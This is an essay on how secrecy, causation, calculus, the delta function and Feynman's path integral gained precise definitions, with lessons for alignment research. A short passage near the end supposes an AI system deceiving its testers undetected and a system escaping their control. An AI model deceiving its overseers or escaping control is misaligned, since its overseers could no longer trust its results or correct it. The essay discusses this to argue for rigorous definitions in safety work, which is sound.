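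The noisy-channel theorem also met objections. Some mathematicians doubted whether random codes were properly codes at all. Edgar Gilbert of Bell Laboratories pointed out in 1952 that a small average error still allows a few messages to fail often, which would be a problem if the messages were telephone numbers. At most half of the messages can have an error rate more than twice the average, so the sender can fix this by dropping the worst half. Each block then carries one bit less. In 1957 Jacob Wolfowitz, a mathematician at Cornell, published a coding theorem that bounds the chance of error for every message.

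## Secrecy and causation, two concepts formalized with recent tools

Claude Shannon studied secret messages while developing his theory of communication, and in October 1949 he published an exact definition of secrecy. It was too strict for most purposes, and a more practical one came only in the 1980s, once there was a theory of how much work a calculation takes. Most of the mathematics needed to formalize causation, by contrast, was old. Both concepts are closer to deception and agency than gravity or a noisy telephone line are, because secrecy involves an adversary and causation involves the effects of actions.

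### Perfect secrecy

Shannon described a secrecy system in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* as a set of reversible ways to scramble a message, one for each key. The sender and receiver agree on a key in advance. The enemy knows everything about the system except the key, and knows how likely each message is. The system has perfect secrecy if these probabilities stay the same whatever scrambled message the enemy intercepts.

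His smallest example has two messages, yes and no, and two equally likely keys. Under key A the sender transmits 0 for yes and 1 for no, and under key B the reverse. Suppose the enemy thinks yes has a probability of 0.7 and then intercepts a 0. A 0 has probability ½ whichever message the sender chose, so the probability of yes is still (0.7 × ½)/½ = 0.7.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. If the enemy intercepts a scrambled message, every original must remain possible, so each original must have a key that produces that scrambled message. No key can produce it from two originals, because the receiver could not tell them apart. If a file of 8 million binary digits could contain any combination of digits, the sender therefore needs a key of 8 million digits to hide it. The next file needs a new key. If the sender hides two votes with the same key, for example, the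 enemy can see whether they agree.

Compressing the message first shortens the required key in proportion, so English text needs a key about half as long. Even so, Shannon recommended perfect secrecy systems only for cases such as correspondence between the highest levels of command, or when there are few possible messages. He also suggested that the sender transmit an encrypted blank when there is nothing to say, so that the enemy can't tell whether a real message was sent.

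Shannon cited Kolmogorov's axioms as a rigorous basis for probability, but his definition of perfect secrecy uses only the much older rule for conditional probability. About thirty years before Shannon published the definition, Gilbert Vernam, an engineer at AT&T, had already invented a cipher that can meet it.

### Secrecy that depends on work

If the key is short, the enemy eventually intercepts enough text to leave only one plausible original. Shannon opened a book at random, took the letters "creas" from the middle of a word, and considered a cipher that shifts every letter by the same secret number of places. After one letter, all 26 shifts were possible. After four, two candidates remained, and the wrong one was more likely, at 63 percent. The fifth letter left only the right one. For a cipher that can replace each letter of the alphabet with any other, about 30 letters are enough.

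At that point the intercepted text determines the message, but finding it could still take anything from an hour to a million years. Shannon proposed to measure this practical secrecy by the average work needed to find the key. The number of keys is a poor guide to that work. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to replace the letters of the alphabet, and a machine that tried a million keys per second would need trillions of years to try them all. Yet people solve such ciphers by hand, because they can guess one letter at a time and check each guess against the usual letter frequencies.

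Shannon wanted ciphers that would resist every method of attack, including unknown ones. One approach he suggested was to make breaking the cipher at least as hard as solving a problem known to be laborious. But he could not turn this into a theorem. "It is difficult to define the pertinent ideas involved with sufficient precision," he wrote, and he offered general principles instead.

Shannon lacked a mathematical theory of what makes a problem laborious. Computer scientists developed one, called complexity theory, in the 1960s and 1970s. It counts a procedure as feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. With an input of 100 digits, a procedure that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. The boundary is crude, since *n*⁵⁰ steps would be hopeless in practice, but it is convenient for proofs because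 a feasible procedure that uses another feasible procedure as a part is itself feasible. Shannon's suggestion can then be stated exactly. If any feasible way to break a cipher would also give a feasible way to solve a certain problem, and that problem has no feasible solution, the cipher is safe from feasible attacks.

### Encrypting a yes or no vote

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption, in which anyone can look up a receiver's procedure for encrypting messages, but only the receiver can feasibly reverse it. In the best-known system, RSA, the sender turns the message into a number, raises it to a published power, divides by a published number *n* and sends the remainder. The receiver can reverse this because they know the two primes whose product is *n*.

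No public-key system has perfect secrecy, because an enemy with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message and compare the results with the intercepted one. A definition of secrecy for these systems therefore had to limit the enemy to feasible calculations. The obvious requirement, that nobody can feasibly recover a message from its encryption, is too weak.

Suppose voters send 2 for yes and 5 for no, and the published rule is to cube the number and take the remainder after dividing by 33. Then yes becomes 8, and no becomes 26, since 125 = 3 × 33 + 26. An eavesdropper can apply the same rule to both answers and see which result matches the encrypted vote, without reversing the encryption. This works however large the numbers are.

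Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali were students at Berkeley when they set out to let people play poker over the telephone, where leaking the colour of a card could ruin the game. An earlier scheme had leaked one bit of information about the cards. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982), they compared encryption that leaks partial information to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Close friends will still recognize the person, and strangers can still see the person's height and hair colour.

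They defined security with a guessing game. For any easily computed yes-or-no property of the message, *p* is the chance of guessing it correctly from the prior odds alone. The system is secure if no feasible procedure that is also given the encrypted message can guess correctly with a probability noticeably above *p*. If the electorate is evenly divided, *p* is ½ for the vote, but the eavesdropper who encrypts both answers is right with probability 1.

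Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, gave two versions of the definition. In *semantic security*, seeing the encrypted message must not help an eavesdropper guess any feature of the original noticeably better, whether or not that feature is a yes-or-no property. In the other version, an opponent picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and tries to tell which it was. As the key gets longer, the opponent's advantage over random guessing must eventually fall below one over any fixed power of the key's length. They proved that a system that passes this two-message test is semantically secure, and they described semantic security as Shannon's perfect secrecy for adversaries with limited resources.

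A system that always encrypts a message the same way fails the two-message test, because the opponent can encrypt both messages and compare the results with the encryption they were given. The sender has to use random choices, so that each message has many possible encryptions.

### Definitions and hardness assumptions

Goldwasser and Micali also built a system of this kind. In a small example, the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 2. To vote no, the sender picks a random number that shares no factor with 33, squares it, and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is always 1, 4, 16, 25 or 31. To vote yes, the sender doubles the square before dividing, which gives 2, 8, 17, 29 or 32. The receiver divides the number they receive by 3, and a remainder of 1 means no while a remainder of 2 means yes. An eavesdropper who encrypts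 the correct vote gets the same number only one time in five, and practically never when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

An eavesdropper trying to read votes in the full-sized system would have to work out which numbers come from squares without knowing the primes. Carl Friedrich Gauss discussed this problem in 1801. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that no feasible procedure can solve it noticeably better than guessing.

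For longer messages, the sender encrypts each binary digit separately, and proving that this is safe requires a further argument. Suppose an eavesdropper's program outputs 1 for 70 percent of the encryptions of one 100-digit message and for 50 percent of the encryptions of another. Changing one message into the other a digit at a time takes at most 100 steps, so at least one step changes the rate by 0.2 percentage points or more. Someone with a number of unknown type can use it as the encryption of the digit that changes at that step, and run the program. The output gives a slightly better guess about the number's type than chance, which contradicts the assumption.

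The theorem therefore shows that the system meets the definition if the problem about squares is hard. The definition does not mention squares or primes, and other systems can meet it under other assumptions. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* recounts how, in October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. That December, a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such discoveries can force engineers to replace a scheme, but they do not change the definition of semantic security.

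A definition of secrecy covers only the adversary it describes. Goldwasser and Micali considered a passive eavesdropper, who listens and calculates. Security against an adversary who can also trick the receiver into decrypting chosen messages requires a stronger definition, and cryptographers proposed several around 1990.

I think practical secrecy is a clearer case of a concept waiting for a tool than probability or information. Shannon had much of the idea in 1949 and knew which part he could not make precise. But the definition required more than complexity theory. Cryptographers had that theory and working public-key systems for several years before Goldwasser and Micali asked what an eavesdropper could learn without recovering the whole message.

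### Wright's path diagrams

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that until recently science had no adequate mathematical language for causes. Probability theory alone is not enough. If seeing mud makes it twice as probable that it has rained, then learning that it has rained makes mud twice as probable too, and Kolmogorov's axioms provide no way to tell which causes the other.

Sewall Wright, a geneticist at the US Department of Agriculture, tackled this problem with diagrams in his 1921 article *Correlation and Causation*. One of his questions was how much weight a guinea pig gains from an extra day in the womb. Those born a day later were on average 5.66 grams heavier, but this difference overstates the effect. Guinea pigs in large litters are born earlier, and they would be lighter anyway because they share their mother's nourishment with more siblings.

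Wright drew an arrow from each cause to its effect and gave each arrow a number, the *path coefficient*, for the strength of the direct effect. In a simplified version of his diagram, let *a* be the effect of time in the womb on weight, *b* the effect of litter size on weight, and *c* the effect of litter size on time in the womb. To find the correlation between two variables, one multiplies the coefficients along each path that connects them and adds the results. The correlation is *a* + *bc* between time in the womb and weight, *b* + *ac* between litter size and weight, and *c* between litter size and time in the womb. Measuring the three correlations gives three equations, which can be solved for *a*. By Wright's calculation, the extra day added only 3.34 grams.

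The algebra is easy, but the method assumes that effects are proportional to their causes and add up. It also requires someone to decide where the arrows go. When a critic attacked the method in 1922, Wright replied that he meant to combine correlations with what researchers already knew about the causes, not to deduce causes from correlations alone.

### Observing and intervening

Pearl came to diagrams in the 1980s through a different problem, getting computers to reason from uncertain evidence such as a patient's symptoms. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations of values, far too many to estimate a probability for each. In a *Bayesian network*, arrows connect the variables without forming loops, and each variable needs a probability only for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. If at most three arrows point to each of the thirty variables,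 240 numbers are enough.

In the 1990s Pearl used these networks to describe causes. As Levine explains, each variable's probabilities in such a network represent a separate mechanism, and an intervention replaces one mechanism without changing the others. Seeing smoke makes fire more probable, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not. Pearl wrote P(*y* | *do*(*x*)) for the probability of *y* when someone sets *x* from outside, to distinguish it from P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* when someone observes *x*. Economists had already used a similar idea in 1943, when Trygve Haavelmo treated a policy as a change to one equation in a system that leaves the others in place.

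Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have a severe form of a disease, and doctors treat 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The treated patients do better by 20 percentage points in each group but worse overall, because most of them were severe cases. In the diagram, severity *s* has arrows to treatment *t* and recovery *r*, and treatment has an arrow to recovery. The network's probabilities therefore multiply as

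P(*s*, *t*, *r*) = P(*s*) × P(*t* | *s*) × P(*r* | *s*, *t*).

The middle factor describes how doctors choose whom to treat. An intervention that treats everyone sets this factor to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Half the patients have severe cases, so the probability of recovery is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. If nobody receives treatment, it is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%. Among the patients doctors actually treat, the recovery rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, because 80% of them have severe cases. Among untreated patients, it is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%.

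The table alone does not show which comparison is right. Suppose instead that doctors had tossed a coin for each patient, and that "severe" described symptoms a week later, which the treatment itself made more common. All the probabilities could be the same, and the only difference between the diagrams would be that the arrow now runs from treatment to severity. No arrow would point to treatment, so intervening would give the same results as observing, and the treatment would reduce recovery from 62 to 58 percent.

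Researchers have since added nodes for decisions and utilities to such graphs, to describe agents.

### Effects without graphs

Jerzy Neyman had defined causal effects without any diagram in 1923, in a Polish paper on field trials. He supposed that each plot has a definite yield for every variety a farmer might plant there, although the farmer plants only one and sees only its yield. The effect of switching from one variety to another is the difference between their average yields over all the plots. If the farmer assigns varieties at random, the difference between the observed averages is an unbiased estimate of this effect.

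In 1974 the statistician Donald Rubin extended these *potential outcomes* to studies without random assignment. In the medical example, let *Y*₁ be 1 if a patient would recover with treatment and 0 otherwise, and let *Y*₀ be the same without treatment. The effect of treatment is the average of *Y*₁ minus the average of *Y*₀. An analyst can observe only one of the two for each patient, so has to assume something about the other. Suppose that among patients of equal severity, doctors' treatment choices are unrelated to *Y*₁ and *Y*₀. Then the treated severe patients are typical of all severe patients, so *Y*₁ averages 50 percent among the severe cases and, by the same reasoning, 90 percent among the mild ones. Across all patients, *Y*₁ averages 70 percent and *Y*₀ averages 50 percent, as in Pearl's calculation.

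So causation had a mathematical language before Pearl. Neyman defined an effect exactly with little more than averages, ten years before Kolmogorov's axioms. Poor communication kept his paper from most statisticians, since an English translation of the relevant part appeared only in 1990.

A narrower version of Pearl's claim is more convincing. Potential outcomes make it possible to state that doctors' choices are unrelated to *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ among similar patients, but whether this is true can be hard to judge when many variables affect one another. A graph breaks the judgement into smaller ones about which variables directly affect which.

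For example, suppose half the patients live near a clinic and, independently, half have jobs that require physical fitness. Doctors treat 80 percent of those who live near the clinic and 20 percent of the others. The treatment has no effect. Of the patients whose jobs require fitness, 80 percent recover, and 20 percent of the others do. Treated and untreated patients both recover 50 percent of the time, so comparing them without adjustment correctly shows no effect.

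The analyst also knows who had a check-up before the treatment, but comparing patients with the same record can make a useless treatment look harmful. Suppose people had a check-up if they lived near a clinic or if their job required one, as all the fit jobs do. Among those with a check-up, 53 percent of treated patients and 70 percent of untreated ones recover, because someone who had a check-up despite living far away must have a fit job. Without a check-up, 20 percent recover either way. Three quarters of the patients had a check-up, so the adjusted recovery rates are 45 percent with treatment and 57.5 percent without.

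In the graph, the only path between treatment and recovery runs through the check-up, where two arrows meet. Under Pearl's rules, such a path creates an association only if the analyst adjusts for the variable where the arrows meet, so the analyst should not adjust for the check-up. In the earlier example, arrows point from severity to both treatment and recovery, so the analyst has to adjust for severity. Rubin and Pearl argued in 2008 and 2009 about examples like the check-up. Rubin maintained that analysts should generally adjust for what they know about patients before treatment. An analyst can also get the right answer with potential outcomes, but the notation does not highlight the danger of adjusting for the check-up.

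Graphs also led to theorems that nobody had proved with potential outcomes alone. In 1995 Pearl published three rules for replacing probabilities that contain *do* with ordinary ones. In 2006 two teams independently proved that these rules are complete, meaning that whenever a graph and the observed probabilities determine the effect of an intervention, repeated use of the rules will find it. The mathematics behind the rules is mainly conditional probability and elementary graph theory. People had mostly lacked the idea of treating interventions as a separate operation with its own rules, though Pearl's work on networks for computers gave him a good place to start.

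Some causal questions need more than the probabilities under each intervention. In the medical example, 70 percent of patients would recover with treatment and 50 percent without, but the share who recover *because* of the treatment is still unknown. It is 20 percent if the treatment harms nobody, but could be as high as 40 percent if the treatment prevents another 20 percent from recovering. The share cannot be determined from a trial that records only treatment, severity and recovery, because nobody is both treated and untreated. In the notation of potential outcomes, it is simply the share of patients with *Y*₁ = 1 and *Y*₀ = 0. Pearl's graphs can also express it if each variable is a definite function of its causes and some unobserved factors. Causal definitions of deception rely on models of this kind.

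## Theories that went ahead before their mathematics was ready

Isaac Newton developed his calculus in the 1660s, and for about 150 years mathematicians and astronomers used it without a sound definition of the derivative, its central concept. Physicists later used the delta function and the path integral without a sound definition of either. These cases are the best evidence that people can build a successful theory first and make its concepts exact afterwards.

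### Newton's vanishing increment

The derivative of a quantity is the rate at which it changes. To find the derivative of *x*², Newton let *x* grow by a small increment *o*. The square then grows by

(*x* + *o*)² − *x*² = 2*xo* + *o*².

Dividing by *o* gives 2*x* + *o*, and letting *o* vanish leaves 2*x*. For example, the area of a square field with 3-metre sides grows at a rate of 6 square metres per metre of side.

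In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley called vanishing increments like *o* "ghosts of departed quantities". He objected that the division requires *o* to be nonzero, but the last step treats it as zero. Anyone may drop an assumption, he wrote, but they must then also drop whatever they derived from it, including 2*x*. If *o* is zero from the start, *x* doesn't grow and there is nothing to divide.

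Berkeley accepted the results of calculus. He thought mathematicians reached them because their errors cancelled, and he could show this for the tangent to a parabola. On the curve *y*² = 4*x*, the tangent at (1, 2) meets the *x*-axis 2 units to the left of that point. The curve also passes through the nearby point (1.21, 2.2). Treating the curve between these points as part of the tangent puts the meeting point 2 × 0.21/0.2 = 2.1 units to the left, which is too far. But mathematicians calculated the rise in *y* with a rule that ignores the square of that rise, and got 0.21 instead of 0.2. With this second error, the distance becomes 2 × 0.21/0.21 = 2, which is correct.

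Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass repaired the definition of the derivative in the nineteenth century. The derivative is the number *L* such that, for any tolerance ε, the ratio of the function's increase to the variable's increase *o* stays within ε of *L* for every small enough nonzero *o*. For *x*², the ratio is 2*x* + *o*, which is within ε of 2*x* whenever *o* is smaller than ε. The division is legitimate because *o* is never zero.

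That definition uses only arithmetic and inequalities, which Newton had. Berkeley's arguments prompted Colin Maclaurin and others to look for firmer foundations, according to the Mathematical Association of America, but most users of calculus had little reason to wait, because they could check a rule by trying it. Lengthening the field's sides from 3 to 3.001 metres adds 0.006001 square metres, almost exactly six times the extra length. Astronomers could check long calculations against the sky. Alexis Clairaut predicted that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on 13 March.

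Mistakes lasted longer in pure mathematics. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if an endless sum of continuous functions converges, the total is continuous too. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception,

sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − …,

which equals *x*/2 until *x* reaches π and then jumps from π/2 to −π/2. Mathematicians needed another two decades to find the condition that Cauchy's theorem lacked.

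### The delta function

In 1927 the physicist Paul Dirac introduced a function δ(*x*) that is zero everywhere except at *x* = 0, yet has a total area of 1 under its graph. Electrical engineers already used something similar for sudden pulses. Suppose a bat hits a stationary 1-kilogram ball, which leaves at 1 metre per second. If the contact lasts a thousandth of a second, the average force is 1,000 newtons. If it lasts a millionth of a second, the average force is a million newtons. Force times duration is 1 newton-second in both cases, and the delta function describes the limiting case in which the blow takes no time.

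No ordinary function can be zero everywhere except at a single point and still have a nonzero area under it. A single point has length zero, so the function's Lebesgue integral is zero however high the spike is.

Laurent Schwartz made Dirac's delta function, δ, precise in the 1940s with his theory of distributions. A distribution is a continuous linear rule that assigns a number to every *test function* φ, meaning a smooth function that is zero outside some finite interval. An ordinary function *f* gives such a rule, which multiplies φ by *f* and integrates the product. If *f* is a spike of height *n* and width 1/*n* around zero, the result is the average of φ over the width of the spike, which tends to φ(0) as the spike gets narrower. Schwartz therefore defined δ as the rule that assigns φ(0) to φ.

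He could also differentiate functions that jump. For smooth *f*, integration by parts gives ∫*f*′φ = −∫*f*φ′, because φ is zero at both ends. The right-hand side makes sense even when *f* has no derivative, so Schwartz used it as the definition. The ball's velocity is 0 before time zero and 1 afterwards, and its derivative assigns to φ the number

−∫₀^∞ φ′(*t*) *dt* = φ(0),

which is δ. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration therefore holds even for an instantaneous blow.

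Some of the mathematics behind Dirac's δ already existed when he introduced it. Johann Radon's general measures of 1913 include one that gives size 1 to every set containing zero and size 0 to every other set, and integrating a smooth function φ against this measure gives φ(0). But physicists also use the derivative of δ, for instance to describe two opposite charges very close together. That derivative assigns −φ′(0) to φ, which no measure can do.

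Schwartz's theory also explains why some manipulations fail. Squaring a spike of height *n* and width 1/*n* gives a spike of height *n*² and the same width, with area *n*² × 1/*n* = *n*. This area grows without limit as the spike narrows, so δ² has no sensible value. Similar products arise in quantum field theory when particles interact at a point, and they are one source of the infinite answers that troubled physicists.

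### Feynman's sum over histories

In the 1940s Richard Feynman proposed calculating how likely a particle is to travel from one place to another by adding up a contribution from every conceivable path. Each contribution is an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on the path. Arrows for paths close to the one Newton's laws predict point in nearly the same direction and reinforce one another, while most others cancel. For a field, a "path" is a complete history of its values throughout space and time. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in *Missed Opportunities* (1972) that the sum gives all the right answers if nobody worries about justifying it, but is "mathematical nonsense" if taken literally.

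A sum over a continuous range of histories requires a measure, and since the arrow for each history has the same length, the measure should treat all histories alike. This fails in infinitely many dimensions. Suppose a ball of radius 1 contains a smaller ball of radius ¼ centered halfway out along each axis. The small balls do not overlap, and they all have the same volume. There are three of them in three dimensions, but infinitely many in infinitely many dimensions. If each has a volume greater than zero, then by countable additivity the large ball has infinite volume.

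Dyson noted that the sum has a rigorous meaning when particles do not interact, as a complex-valued version of Norbert Wiener's average over random paths. For weak interactions, physicists calculate a series of corrections, and they can also give each one a rigorous meaning. Such calculations agree with the measured magnetism of the electron to about one part in a trillion.

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published a theory that seemed to imply charged particles without mass, which nobody had seen. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports Yang's later explanation that they published because the theory was beautiful, and because field theory had already succeeded marvellously without a precise mathematical description and so might overcome this difficulty too. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier but did not publish them, because he could not believe in the particles.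 Yang–Mills theory is now the basis of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force.

In January 2026, *Perspectives on QCD, Topology and the Strong CP Problem* still described the sum over histories for quantum chromodynamics as a formal expression, although the theory is among the most successful in physics. That October, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* presents this as part of a larger result that also concerns quantum chromodynamics and extensions of the Standard Model of particle physics. The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, proving that the lightest possible excitation has a positive mass, remains open. It still carries a million-dollar prize, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*.

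A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof, which the model had written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether the model had proved the theorem that was announced. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Strawson's worry that formalization changes the subject therefore applies even to a computer-checked proof.

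Feynman's path integral has still been made rigorous only in part. *Path Integrals on Functional Lattices* (2026) turns it into an ordinary integral at any finite resolution, but does not prove in general that the results converge in four dimensions as the resolution improves. Some formulas cannot be made to work at all. Physicists' rough calculations suggested that, for the simplest interacting field, the interaction disappears in four dimensions at infinitely fine resolution, and *Formalization of QFT* (2026) notes that mathematicians have since proved this.

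### When wrong answers stay hidden

Physicists and astronomers could do without definitions because they could test their answers against observation. When a mathematical manipulation gave a wrong prediction, they could restrict or drop it, even if they did not know why it had failed.

Designers of ciphers usually can't tell from ordinary use whether a cipher is secure. The Vigenère cipher uses a keyword to determine how far to shift each letter, and people called it unbreakable for about three centuries. Charles Babbage broke it in the 1850s without publishing his method, and Friedrich Kasiski published one in 1863. In the meantime, users' messages would have arrived as usual whether or not somebody was reading them.

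A wrong prediction of a comet's return is exposed when the comet arrives late, but successful deception by an AI system, like a broken cipher, can go unnoticed because testers see the same reassuring results as they would from an honest system. Theories of agency are easier to check in some respects, since testers can compare their predictions with what a system does. They cannot easily do this for situations that have not arisen yet, such as one in which the system could escape their control. The success of early calculus is therefore a poor reason to expect that alignment researchers can safely do without definitions.

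### Rocketry without calculus

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* compares alignment research to rocketry in a world that has aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. It appears on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Alfonso, a sceptic, suggests pointing the rocket at the Moon and letting the pilot steer. Beth, a researcher, answers that nobody knows which way to point it, and that a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will probably miss. Her institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round Earth forever. She does not expect anyone to reach the Moon by cannon, but thinks that people who cannot solve this simple problem are not ready for the real one.

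Beth's problem has an easy solution. In a short time *t*, a falling ball drops ½*gt*², where *g* is 9.8 metres per second per second. A ball moving horizontally at speed *v* covers a distance *vt*, over which the Earth's surface curves away by (*vt*)²/2*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius. These two distances are equal when *v*² = *gR*, so at about 7.9 kilometres per second the ball never gets closer to the ground.

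This calculation uses only Pythagoras's theorem and Galileo's law of falling bodies. It mainly requires the idea that an orbit is a kind of fall. A flight to the Moon is harder to calculate because the pull of gravity changes along the way, but Newton's calculus is enough for it, even without rigorous foundations. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore supports searching for the right concepts and ways to calculate with them, but not waiting for fully rigorous definitions.

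*an extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that reaching the Moon involved many problems besides understanding the mechanics, a lot of them at least as difficult. Engineers solved many of these by learning from failures. NASA's first six Ranger probes all failed, including one that missed the Moon by about 37,000 kilometres in 1962. The miss was obvious, and engineers could build the next probe differently. The comparison is more worrying if alignment researchers get only one attempt, or cannot tell when they have missed. Readers noted that the dialogue does not argue for either point, and one objected that an AI system's values could probably tolerate far more error than a rocket's path.

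### Signs of a missing tool

One sign that a concept needs new mathematics is that people can name a sentence or object that existing mathematics cannot express or construct. Kolmogorov knew that his 1933 construction gave no probability to the event that a path is continuous, and Shannon knew in 1949 that he could not define the work needed to break a cipher. This is probably the most useful of the three signs, because researchers can look for it before the tool exists. It can mislead them, though, because the object may be impossible. For example, a mathematician could have spent years trying to construct the simplest interacting field in four dimensions, which does not exist. People can also need a tool without being able to say what for. Einstein worked on gravity for about five years before he had a precise question for Grossmann.

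Independent attempts may also fail at the same place. *Perturbative algebraic quantum field theory and beyond* (2025) reported that nobody had constructed an interacting theory in four dimensions within its framework, and that other rigorous approaches had the same trouble. But people can also get stuck at the same place because they share a false assumption. In the nineteenth century, several mathematicians modelled light as waves in an elastic solid, the ether. Such a solid should also carry compression waves, which nobody had observed in light, and they repeatedly struggled to remove these waves from their models. Better mathematics could not have saved the models, because there is no such solid. Einstein's three-year detour is a milder warning, since one identity he lacked had already been published.

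A third sign is that several people succeed soon after the tool arrives. René Descartes and Pierre de Fermat introduced coordinate geometry in the 1630s, and Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz independently developed calculus within the next half-century. This evidence comes too late to help anyone still stuck, and what is new need not be mathematics. Several capacity formulas appeared in 1948 after new experience with noise, but the logarithms in them were centuries old.

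All three signs are easier to find in success stories. Someone who studies only concepts that became precise will find a last missing piece in every case, and may conclude that any vague concept is one piece short. To know how reliable a sign is, one would also have to count the concepts that showed it but never became precise, and historians rarely write about those.

### Missing ideas and missing examples

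A concept may instead need a new idea that uses only familiar mathematics, such as the cannonball's endless fall or Cauchy's way of avoiding a zero increment. Until someone has the idea, the problem can look exactly like a lack of mathematical tools. One way to tell the two apart is to try the smallest case. Probability with six outcomes and secrecy with two messages require hardly any mathematics. If researchers cannot agree on what deception means between two agents with two possible messages, more advanced mathematics probably won't settle the question.

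These theories may also lack examples, as Hildebrandt complained in 1917 of Fréchet's integral. If a definition covers only trivial cases, people have little reason to prefer it to its rivals and little chance of finding its flaws.

### Whether concepts have "true names"

Some concepts may have no precise core, but John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is optimistic that many of the concepts that matter for alignment have one. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he calls a definition a "true name" if it keeps working as intended when someone optimizes hard against it. Most measures fail this test. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In a story Wentworth retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded it for their total weight and got lumps of steel.

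Wentworth's favourite example of a true name is mutual information. He thinks that agency will need similar definitions for its parts, including goals, world-models and optimization. He suggests finding these definitions by comparing many instances of a concept, because its true name should turn up in all of them. The test of a definition is to prove, and to confirm by experiment, that whatever meets it also has the other properties people expect.

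Several readers criticized the example. One pointed out that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. If two fair coins both happen to land heads, heads, tails, those results alone suggest that each coin carries 0.92 bits of information about the other, although the true figure is zero. Wentworth answered that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. If a measure is never more than 1 point off, the option that scores best on it is at most 2 points worse than the best option available. The factory's measures failed because they were very wrong for nails that nobody had thought of making.

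Another reader noted that two signals can each carry no information about a secret and still reveal it together. Suppose the secret is one binary digit. A device emits a random binary digit by radio, and its power use shows whether that digit matches the secret. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the secret from either signal alone but can work it out from both. Engineers must therefore apply the definition of mutual information, which this example does not refute, to everything an eavesdropper could observe at once. The definition does not specify what that includes.

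A more basic objection was that some questions are badly posed. One reader asked what the true name of a crab would be, or of a ghost. Others expected human values to be messy, because they come from a lifetime of particular experiences and partly contradict one another. Wentworth replied that most concepts look messy until someone finds the right definition, and that many able people trying hard and failing would be better evidence of real messiness. But their failure would also be evidence of a missing tool, so it might help to look at how the attempts fail. If every proposed definition of deception meets a different counterexample, the word may cover several loosely related things, but a single obstacle is more likely if they all break down at the same step.

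### Whether anyone can foresee the mathematics

In *Quantised Singularities in the Electromagnetic Field* (1931), Dirac recommended that physicists generalize the existing mathematics first and then look for a physical meaning, instead of waiting for experiments to suggest the right concepts. He observed that physics had come to need a mathematics that "continually shifts its foundations", such as non-Euclidean geometry, although earlier scientists had expected more elaborate work on fixed axioms. He thought the next changes might be too great for anyone to reach directly from the data.

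Dirac's own results with this method were mixed. It produced good candidate theories, but physicists needed experiments to choose among them. His equation for the electron allowed states of negative energy, and in 1930 he proposed that almost all of them are full and that the occasional hole is a proton. Other physicists showed that a hole must have the same mass as an electron, and that electrons would fall into such holes far too quickly for matter to be stable. In the 1931 paper Dirac concluded that a hole would be a new particle, an "anti-electron", and Carl Anderson found it the following year. Dirac also argued in that paper that isolated magnetic poles could exist, and that if they do, electric charge must come in whole multiples of a smallest unit. Physicists have looked for such poles ever since but have not confirmed a discovery.

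Dyson advised looking for places where people use two incompatible concepts side by side and nobody has explained why both work. He thought mathematicians had missed such a chance after 1865, when James Clerk Maxwell published his equations for electricity and magnetism. Maxwell's equations and Newton's laws keep their form under different changes of space and time coordinates. A mathematician who took this difference seriously might have found special relativity decades before Einstein.

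That example benefits from hindsight, but Dyson also named problems that were still open in 1972. One was Feynman's sum, a method that gave physicists correct answers even though existing mathematical theories ruled it out. He was right that this was a gap, and a proof that four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory exists took 54 years. He could say what a solution would have to achieve, but not what it would look like. He also asked for a version of the sum for Einstein's theory of gravity, which the Yang–Mills proof does not provide.

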